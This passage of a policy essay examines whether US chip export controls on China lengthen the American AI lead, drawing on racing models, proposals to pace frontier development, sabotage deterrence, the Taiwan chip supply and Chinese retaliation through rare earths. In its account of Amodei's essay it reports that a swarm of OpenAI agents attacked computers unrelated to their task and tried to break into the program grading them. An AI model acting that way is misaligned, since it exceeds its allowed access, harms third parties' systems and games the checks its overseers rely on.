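The cases also differ in whether an inferior substitute is good enough. A bomb takes a fixed amount of uranium, so low-grade ore and slow centrifuges are eventually enough to make one. But the best computers keep getting faster. India's PARAM supercomputer roughly matched the Cray that India had asked for, but by then the newest Cray was far faster. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, even if Huawei meets its own targets.

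Governments can have both kinds of goal for AI. A government that wants to stay ahead of China in general capability can benefit from a control for as long as the hardware gap lasts. If it wants to keep China from ever having a model that can, say, break into a particular class of network, the control only delays that model by the length of the lag.

Projects without access to a controlled input were not always slower. Britain had access to uranium ore but tested its first atomic bomb three years after the Soviet Union, which lacked that access. Sixteen months after the ban on Intel's chips, China replaced its own record supercomputer with one nearly three times as fast, because its domestic processors were already well advanced. Controls have also rarely reduced the number of projects. The best candidate for a project they stopped is Sugon's exascale supercomputer, which apparently was never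 finished.

In several cases, the effect of the export control can't be separated from other causes, such as central planning in the Soviet Union, sabotage in Iran and, for GLM-5.5, American safeguards against distillation. The Tianhe-2 upgrade is the clearest case because the university had announced a date, Washington blocked the export of a particular part, and the machine was about three years late. But it is only one machine, and its designers might have missed the date anyway.

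### Money and talent as rival explanations

Perhaps Chinese developers trail because they have less money and fewer top researchers, and would trail even with unlimited chips. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to the summary on Caixin Global's page. The comparison leaves out Chinese state funds, which invested $184 billion between 2000 and 2023.

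Qian also reports a large gap in staff. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, and Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Fewer foreign researchers now move to the United States, but most of those already there seem to stay.

These explanations are hard to separate from access to chips. Much of the American money buys chips, and a Chinese company with the same budget couldn't lawfully buy the best ones. DeepSeek's founder said that money had never been his problem, but chips had. Qian adds that researchers avoid Chinese companies partly because scarce compute gives them less freedom to try ideas, so the controls may have caused some of the talent gap. She considers advanced chips and memory the binding constraint. China generates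 about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that helps little without chips to use it.

Chips look less decisive when Chinese developers are compared with developers that face no export controls. The French company Mistral could buy American chips freely, but the model it released in April 2026 scored only about as high as o1 had 16 months earlier, while the best Chinese models that month were five to eight months behind. This somewhat overstates Mistral's lag, because its model was mid-sized. The Chinese company Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, reached GPT-5's score on 7 April 2026, one day before Meta, which has one of the largest chip budgets in the world.

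Access to chips is not enough to put a company at the frontier, and differences of a few months between companies probably depend more on their staff, methods and choices. Chips could still explain much of the gap between China and the United States. China has several capable teams that publish methods and borrow from one another, but none has taken the lead so far.

The remote-access rule may provide a better test than these comparisons. From February 2027, it should take compute away from some Chinese companies without reducing their staff or, at least at first, their money. If Alibaba's models lose ground that year, a sudden shortage of talent would be unlikely to explain it.

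## How the size of a lead affects racing and caution

A project that stops for two months to test a model will fall behind a rival that was one month behind it, but stay ahead of one that was seven months behind. A long lead lets a project be cautious with less risk of losing first place, which is one reason people who worry about AI safety often support export controls. It is less certain that the leader would use the time for caution.

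### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

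The value of μ reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, the team that takes the most risk wins, so no team takes any precautions.

The last parameter is *enmity*, e. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

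Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has 1.6, the second team has 1.3, and e = 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.1, and the second team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. That gives the second team almost a 20% chance of success, while losing gives it nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3. The second team could then win only by giving up safety altogether, which would gain it nothing. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

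leader's safety = lead / enmity

Doubling the lead to 0.6 would cut the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%. Halving the enmity would have the same effect, because the second team would then gain something from the leader's success and have less reason to take risks.

An export control could change both the lead and enmity. If it increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Enmity is hard to measure, but export controls do risk raising it. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development while keeping chips from China, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

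### More teams and better information

The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk here mainly because they shrink the gap between the best two teams. That gap averages μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so with μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

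Surprisingly, information about capabilities also raises the risk. A team that doesn't know any team's capabilities, including its own, has to choose one level of safety for every situation. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks to compensate. If they also know each other's, a leader with a close rival lowers its level of safety. AI companies are probably closest to this last case, since they publish test scores, though they can hide unreleased models.

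A larger field can be safer, however, when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages depend on a few strong assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that only the winner's safety matters and that coming second has no commercial value. Real AI companies can earn good money in second place, which should make them less willing to gamble. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. No government in the model sets rules, and the teams can't make agreements. Every team also knows how dangerous its choices are. A team that wrongly believed the danger was tiny would skimp on safety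 even without a rival.

### The case for spending a lead on caution

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the simplest form of the argument for a long lead. The larger the American lead over China, the less reason the United States has to race. Speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing later, by letting the United States slow down when it matters most. Forethought puts that period between human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability, when the systems first threaten human survival and safety work is especially valuable.

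In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing down now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

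Amodei's plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says the lead over China limits the second step, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, along with measures against distillation and the theft of models.

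The lead is too short for the full plan. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and stopping all chip smuggling and foreign compute rentals might add a little over four, for a total just under a year. If compute grows 2.5× and efficiency triples each year, a two-year lag would require the leader to have 56 times the follower's compute. Hardware controls might therefore create enough of a lead for most of the shorter slowdown Amodei has in mind, but almost certainly not for the longer one.

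### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considered the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over a Chinese developer, or about half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

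The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because the delay postpones only pretraining, while the company's other research continues.

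*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. These waits would have a larger effect than the six-week delay because they would apply to one model after another. The table gives the project's median estimates, which assume that a company follows the rule for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

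| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effects are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

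The estimate of two to three days leaves out Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay, which were to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Someone who stole the weights could eliminate the lead overnight, so better security may matter much more than the delay. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety work.

Outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share-listing filing, which warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something.

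A better example of a company using its lead to be cautious is Anthropic, which held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So companies sometimes give up part of a lead, but none has yet given up close to a year.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping safety researchers. A three-year lag would require a compute advantage of more than 400 to 1, so if he is right, no realistic hardware control would provide enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States advance as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China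 down.

### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

Amodei and Lifland both treat the lead as something a slowdown uses up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would shrink the lead by less than this suggests, because Chinese developers make part of their progress by following American ones. The article compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Chinese developers can distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy specialised training data once it gets cheaper.

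The Institute for Progress put the compute of the top American companies at about 16 times that of the top Chinese ones, which by itself should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. If American companies delayed releasing new models by an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might barely change.

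Limits on American compute would shorten the lead more. By the lag formula, halving the leader's compute removes about four months from the lag. That is more than half of a seven-month lead, but ChinaTalk is probably right that a moderate limit would not eliminate the lead. A long halt could, because Chinese developers would slow down as they ran out of American work to follow but would not stop.

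This argument creates a problem for Amodei's plan. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. If safeguards like these keep working, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would use up the larger lead faster.

### Whether any lead would be large enough

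Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei doesn't give a number either, but he wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

Qian thinks the obstacle is mainly psychological. When tests show Chinese models months behind, people point to other supposed Chinese advantages, such as electricity, engineers, data or the popularity of China's open models. She considers most of these fears mistaken or irrelevant to the frontier. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, for example, so Chinese developers train largely on the same Western internet as American ones. But as long as any such advantage seems threatening, people have a reason to get further ahead before slowing down.

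The record since 2023 mostly supports her. American models have led the whole time, and the gap in capability has roughly doubled as progress has sped up, yet the US government has not used the lead to slow development. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". One practical answer would be to decide in advance how large a lead is enough to slow down, for example with a law that slows American development whenever government testers find a lead of more than nine months, but none of the proposals here does that.

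The leader can also use its lead to move faster. Forethought points out that if a government builds a lead to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a longer lead. Amodei accepts that companies face a version of this problem. He wants Anthropic to be ahead so that its safety practices influence others, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that this encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy the safety practices, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

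### Rivals in the same country

In the racing model with full information, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the team in second place. If an American company is two months ahead of another American company and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, an export control that sets the Chinese company back three months doesn't make the leader safer, because the American rival is still two months behind.

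Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that even if every company agreed a slowdown would be safer, none would want to go first, because rivals could take its customers, investors and researchers. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. But OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more tests, so competition doesn't rule out caution entirely.

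Amodei's second step is meant to deal with this. A legally required waiting period would delay every American company at once, so none would fall behind another by waiting. Companies could also agree on limits among themselves, but they would need protection from antitrust law. Once the American companies were slowing down together, China would become the nearest unrestrained rival, and the lead over it would start to matter. Export controls therefore improve safety much more when combined with domestic rules. Without such rules, they mostly affect which country's companies are racing.

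### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against the race itself. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that the greater this advantage is, the more dangerous the race becomes. If governments know the advantage would be decisive, a state that is about to lose has a strong motive to attack or sabotage the leader. A system powerful enough to defeat a rival state would also be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and racing leaves them less time to prevent that. If they did keep control, the few people in charge could have enough power to undermine democracy at home.

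One paper concludes that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears being left behind. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, ways to verify that the other side is holding back would be more useful than a longer lead.

This is convincing if both governments take the dangers seriously. If one of them believes it could win safely, it still prefers to race, and verification won't change its mind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes such a case, in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the second country stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its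 chip supply is cut. But that finding concerns what the second country wants to do, and a country with few chips may want to sprint and not get very far.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, starts from nearly the opposite premise, that no lead lasts long enough to be decisive. He argues that AI methods spread so quickly that a country which drops its safety rules gets a few months' advantage and a lasting increase in danger. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages like these are a poor measure of a lead, and the lag in months has been fairly steady, so leads seem to last longer than he suggests. But his argument doesn't depend on leads disappearing, because even a steady seven-month lead is a small gain in exchange for permanently weaker safety rules, unless something decisive happens in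 that time.

### Pooling scarce chips

A country short of chips can shorten its lag by pooling them, which leaves it with fewer projects but makes one of them faster. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the best way to reduce the number of teams, but in their model a merged team is no more capable on average than the teams that formed it. If pooling chips makes the merged team more capable, the leader may face a closer rival. Suppose the earlier leader, at 1.6, has a domestic rival at 1.3 and several Chinese rivals at 0.9. If the Chinese teams merge into one at 1.4, the leader's lead falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and with e = 1 its safety falls by the same amount. A merged team at 1.2 would change neither, because the domestic rival would still be closer.

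The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how China might pool its AI resources. In the story, export controls leave China with about 12% of the world's AI compute. In mid-2026 the Chinese government nationalises AI research and puts the leading companies into a collective led by a fictional firm, DeepCent. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single secure site beside a nuclear power plant.

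Forethought raises the possibility that merging US projects could also prompt Beijing to merge China's. That would leave the American lead unchanged, or shorten it if China proved better at centralising. Forethought also warns that a merged project might lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. It leans against a single Western project, mainly because so much power in one organisation could make a coup or a lasting dictatorship easier.

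Beijing does not appear to be pooling compute so far. It divided its January approval for H200 imports among three companies, and DeepSeek reportedly got less than a tenth of the Huawei chips it wanted. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a policy of backing one company. Moonshot, another leading developer, had to rent most of its training compute abroad.

Some weaker evidence points the other way. China's planning agency now approves each H200 purchase, so it could send all the imports to one buyer. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would take a large share of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. But those chips equal only about 3% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated China had in April, and DeepSeek plans to use them to run models. A secret state project could exist without appearing in this evidence, although one that took half of China's chips would be hard to hide from the companies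 that lost them.

The remote-access rule could also concentrate chips and engineers in fewer companies, without Beijing ordering it, if it bankrupts small developers such as Moonshot. This pooling would be slower and less complete than the pooling in *AI 2027*.

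## Whether denial of hardware provokes attack, sabotage or retaliation

A long lead may give the leading country time for caution, but it also gives the country behind a reason to act before the gap widens. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND calls *preventive attack* the most relevant path from an AI race to war. In such an attack, a state uses force, cyberattacks or sabotage to halt a rival's progress while it still can.

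### Why a state might fight sooner rather than later

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The weaker one could win 50 by fighting now, but its losses from the war would be 25, leaving it with 25. If it waits, its rival will become strong enough to leave it only 20, so it does slightly better by fighting. In general, it fights if the drop in what it can win is larger than its losses from war. Here the drop is 30 and the losses are 25.

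Both states would prefer a deal that let the weaker one keep 40, because the stronger one would lose from a war too. But nothing would make the stronger state keep its promise once it was further ahead. The political scientist James Fearon described this as a *commitment problem* in 1995. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, apply the same reasoning to AI far beyond human ability. Their example is that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes.

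An effective export control makes the drop larger. If the weaker state could expect to keep 40 with free access to chips, it would have no reason to fight for 25. The motive for preventive attack therefore grows with the gap between AI projects.

The size of the drop depends on what a lead in AI is worth, and Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks strategists overrate it. He argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because nobody could test the plan and the defender could move, hide or copy its weapons. The country ahead in AI could therefore grow much richer and still be unable to conquer or safely coerce China. If Beijing agrees with him, it has little reason to start a war over chips. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false belief that a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence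 could be just as dangerous as a true one.

China might also be content to come second. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which Beijing lets the Americans work out how to build the technology, steals what it can and expects to put it to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive because it would disrupt the research China was copying. This strategy makes sense with a seven-month lag, but it would be much less attractive if hardware controls stretched the lag to two or three years.

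The leader can also have a motive to attack. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A state that expected its lead to be brief might want to make it permanent by attacking, so some danger remains even when the gap is narrow.

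### The oil embargo of 1941

The American oil embargo on Japan is the usual example of the danger of withholding a vital supply. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a desperate state that started a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders could plausibly feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in AI.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, closer to the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and American officials then refused to release the money Japan needed to buy oil. Britain and the Dutch took similar steps. Japan had 40 to 50 million barrels in storage, enough for perhaps two years of peace or 18 months of war.

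Japan's shrinking oil stock limited how long its government could wait. On 6 September an imperial conference decided to finish preparing for war by late October. A second conference, on 5 November, set a deadline of the start of December for diplomacy, and on 1 December the government chose war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, 19 weeks after the freeze, and invaded South-East Asia to take the oil it could no longer buy.

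The political scientist Dale Copeland uses the case in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) to support a theory of trade expectations. The theory holds that leaders of a state that depends on trade have good reason to keep the peace while they expect the trade to continue, but that its dependence gives them a reason for war once they expect to be cut off. Copeland argues that Japan's leaders chose war largely because they had lost hope of getting oil and other materials on terms they could accept. An obvious objection is that Japan's own conquests had led to the embargo.

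Copeland's theory suggests that China's expectations about future chip sales matter more than the number of chips it can buy this year. By that standard, Washington's repeated policy changes on the H20 and H200 were a bad sign for Beijing. But China has expected restrictions for at least a decade and has responded mainly by building its own chip industry, an option Japan barely had with oil.

The analogy with chips fails in several other ways:

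- **Speed:** A navy burns its oil, but a data centre can use the same chips for years. China falls further behind each year without new chips, but it has no date on which its AI industry stops.
- **Breadth:** Oil and the asset freeze affected Japan's whole economy and armed forces. The most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips, by an estimate that Belfield (2024) cites in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.
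- **What force can win:** Japan could capture oilfields and repair them. China could not expect to capture TSMC's factories and keep them running, because they need foreign machines, software, parts and engineers.
- **Nuclear weapons:** Japan hoped the United States would tire of a long war and negotiate. A war between China and the United States could destroy both.

China has not launched an attack in the roughly four years since the October 2022 chip rules. This is some evidence that a chip embargo is less provocative than an oil embargo. But restricted chips have kept reaching China, and Chinese AI has stayed close behind American AI, so we don't yet know how Beijing would react to controls that clearly worked.

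### Whether chip controls make war over Taiwan more likely

Most of the world's advanced chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. According to the idea of a *silicon shield*, China won't attack the island because it needs the factories, and the United States will defend it for the same reason. One argument against export controls is that they weaken China's reason not to attack. If TSMC can't make AI chips for Chinese companies, China has less to lose from a war that stops the factories, while American developers would lose most of their new supply.

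A war could shrink the rest of the world's lead over China in compute. By rough estimates, China had 2.8 million H100e in April 2026 and the rest of the world had 17 million, so R was about 6. If Nvidia added 23 million outside China over the next year in peacetime and Chinese factories added 1 million, R would rise to about 11. If a war stopped all production except China's, R would instead fall to about 4.5 after a year and 3.6 after two.

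However, about 1 million of China's H100e were in rented data centres abroad, and a war would probably cut China off from them. R would then jump to about 10 at the start of the war, and Chinese factories would need a year to bring it back to about 6.5, even if they could keep working without foreign materials and spare parts. The remote-access rule would take away many of these rented chips in peacetime, so China would have less to lose from a war.

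Still, AI chips are probably a minor part of any Chinese decision about Taiwan. Beijing claimed the island 38 years before TSMC was founded. Its leaders presumably care more about nationalism, any Taiwanese move towards formal independence, and whether the United States would fight. Matthew Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, has questioned whether the silicon shield exists, arguing that Beijing does not always act in ways that seem rational to democratic audiences. If it does not exist, the controls cannot have made an attack more likely by weakening it.

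A war would also be ruinous for reasons unrelated to AI. A US government analysis estimated that a Chinese blockade would cost the world economy up to $2.5 trillion, and Bloomberg estimated $5 trillion. China imported more than $100 billion of Taiwanese chips in 2021, and the controls do not restrict most of that trade, so they have probably reduced China's total losses from a war only slightly. They have changed relative losses more, because a war would now hurt American AI more than Chinese AI.

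That imbalance will grow if Chinese factories improve while American developers still depend on Taiwan. Building more chip factories in the United States would reduce it, but might also give the US government less reason to defend Taiwan.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that fears falling behind might sabotage a rival's AI project instead of starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence based on this possibility, called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state tries to get sole control of an AI system vastly better than people at nearly everything, its rivals will disable the project. They might start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally strike data centres. Because every government expects this, none should make the attempt.

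The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls *mutual assured destruction*, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. MAIM instead relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM therefore doesn't require a state to survive a first strike, or even to know who sabotaged it.

Hendrycks and colleagues pair this deterrence with chip controls, whose stated aim is to keep chips from rogue actors. This makes sense because a terrorist group may not respond to threats and has no large data centres to threaten. But American controls mainly target China, one of the powers that MAIM is supposed to keep in balance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.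 Withholding chips could put more countries in that position.

Deterrence by sabotage also requires governments to know how far their rivals have got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often won't. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake a new cloud service for a dangerous project and attack for no reason. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say that it comes from any race to build superintelligence, and that MAIM would at least give governments a reason to agree on inspections.

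Several near-simultaneous projects make the problem worse. Six American developers, including OpenAI, matched GPT-5's level within a year. If all six approached a dangerous capability together and Chinese intelligence had a 90% chance of noticing each one, it would have only a 53% chance of noticing them all. If each project also had a 5% chance of causing a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 26%. These figures assume that the projects are independent and, generously, that Chinese intelligence can watch six companies as closely as one.

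Sabotage would also achieve less if several projects were close together. Disabling a project that is two years ahead could gain a rival two years, but disabling one that is two months ahead of another American company would gain only two months. To gain more, a government would have to disable all the leading projects at once, which would look much more like war. A single attack would therefore be less tempting, but the threat of sabotage would also be a weaker deterrent.

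It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible, because there could be hundreds of targets and there is no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose as the threshold any project in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic, replies that such a project might succeed within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections it would take months to years. They add that a vague threshold can still work, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. That example is only partly reassuring, because a research project can cross a threshold without anyone outside noticing, whereas a cyberattack on a power grid is obvious once it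 happens.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, gives a different reason for scepticism. American and Chinese AI are only months apart, so neither country may be able to get a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI does its own research. If they are right, export controls matter more, because automated research would also run on chips.

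Even a credible threat might not make a government stop its project. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and a third RAND colleague observe that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods.

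But better protection could make the situation more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This argument conflicts with Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, which needs strong security so that nobody can steal the leader's models. A company can't easily improve its security against theft without also improving its security against sabotage.

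Retaliation in kind is a poor way to deter attacks on a country's AI industry. A state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own industry in return for greater damage to the leader's, a trade that Mueller compares to giving up a rook for a queen. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making attacks less useful instead, by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive one and continue. Spare capacity and quick repairs don't threaten other countries, though they cost money and may slow development. For a country worried about provoking its rival, this seems a better investment than sabotage.

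### How China has retaliated so far

China's known retaliation has been economic. Its strongest option is to restrict the supply of *rare earths*, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory equipment. China mines about 70% of the world's supply and refines about 90%.

| Date | Action by the United States or its allies | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking machines | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
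| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and more chipmaking equipment | A ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, announced the next day |
| April 2025 | President Trump announces large tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them |
| September 2025 | BIS extends controls to affiliates of listed companies | In October, licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |

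China's April licence requirements for magnet exports were a response to tariffs, so they are not evidence of what chip controls provoke. They did show that China could disrupt US manufacturing. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets. The US restricted exports of chip design software to China that month, partly to put pressure on China, and lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to speed up its licences.

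China's October measures are the clearest case of retaliation against export controls, coming ten days after the affiliates rule. China borrowed the American idea of controlling foreign goods made with domestic inputs, and provided for case-by-case review of rare earths used in advanced chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then agreed on a truce with Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October measures for a year, and the United States did the same with the affiliates rule. China's April licence system stayed in force.

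Beijing got the affiliates rule, a significant American export control, suspended without using force. The rule would have covered thousands of companies, including many that blacklisted firms could use to buy chips and equipment. China's leverage over rare earths may now limit how far Washington can tighten its controls, which is a more immediate effect than any risk of war. It also gives Beijing a much safer option than attacking Taiwan or American data centres.

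China's leverage will probably shrink as other countries build their own rare-earth mines and refineries. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. China's controls give the United States a reason to find substitutes, just as American controls do for China.

### What controls do to a later agreement

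Governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI would need a way to check compliance. Chips are a natural thing to check because few companies make them. Belfield notes that each dual-use good controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

One proposal is a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check that countries followed them. Only countries that complied could import advanced chips in large numbers. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't buy a large stock and then leave. A registry of chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes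 using similar tools to stop any training run above a set amount of compute.

Belfield acknowledges that his own proposal would give countries more reason to smuggle chips, find methods that need less compute and build their own supply chains. He replied in 2024 that the existing controls already created these incentives, that smuggling was fairly small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. The first point is still right, but the other two are now much less convincing. Smuggling has become one of China's main sources of chips, and Meituan has trained a large model entirely on Chinese ones.

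A second supply chain makes a registry much less useful. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, which is under 4% of Nvidia's expected output but enough to fill nearly four typical frontier clusters. A registry that left out Huawei could miss all of them.

It also reduces what the United States can offer in exchange for inspections. If compute grows 2.5× and efficiency triples each year, giving a Chinese project enough American chips to bring R from 15 down to 5 would shorten its lag by about six and a half months. If Chinese chips had already brought R down to 7.5, using American chips to bring it down to 5 would shorten the lag by less than two and a half months.

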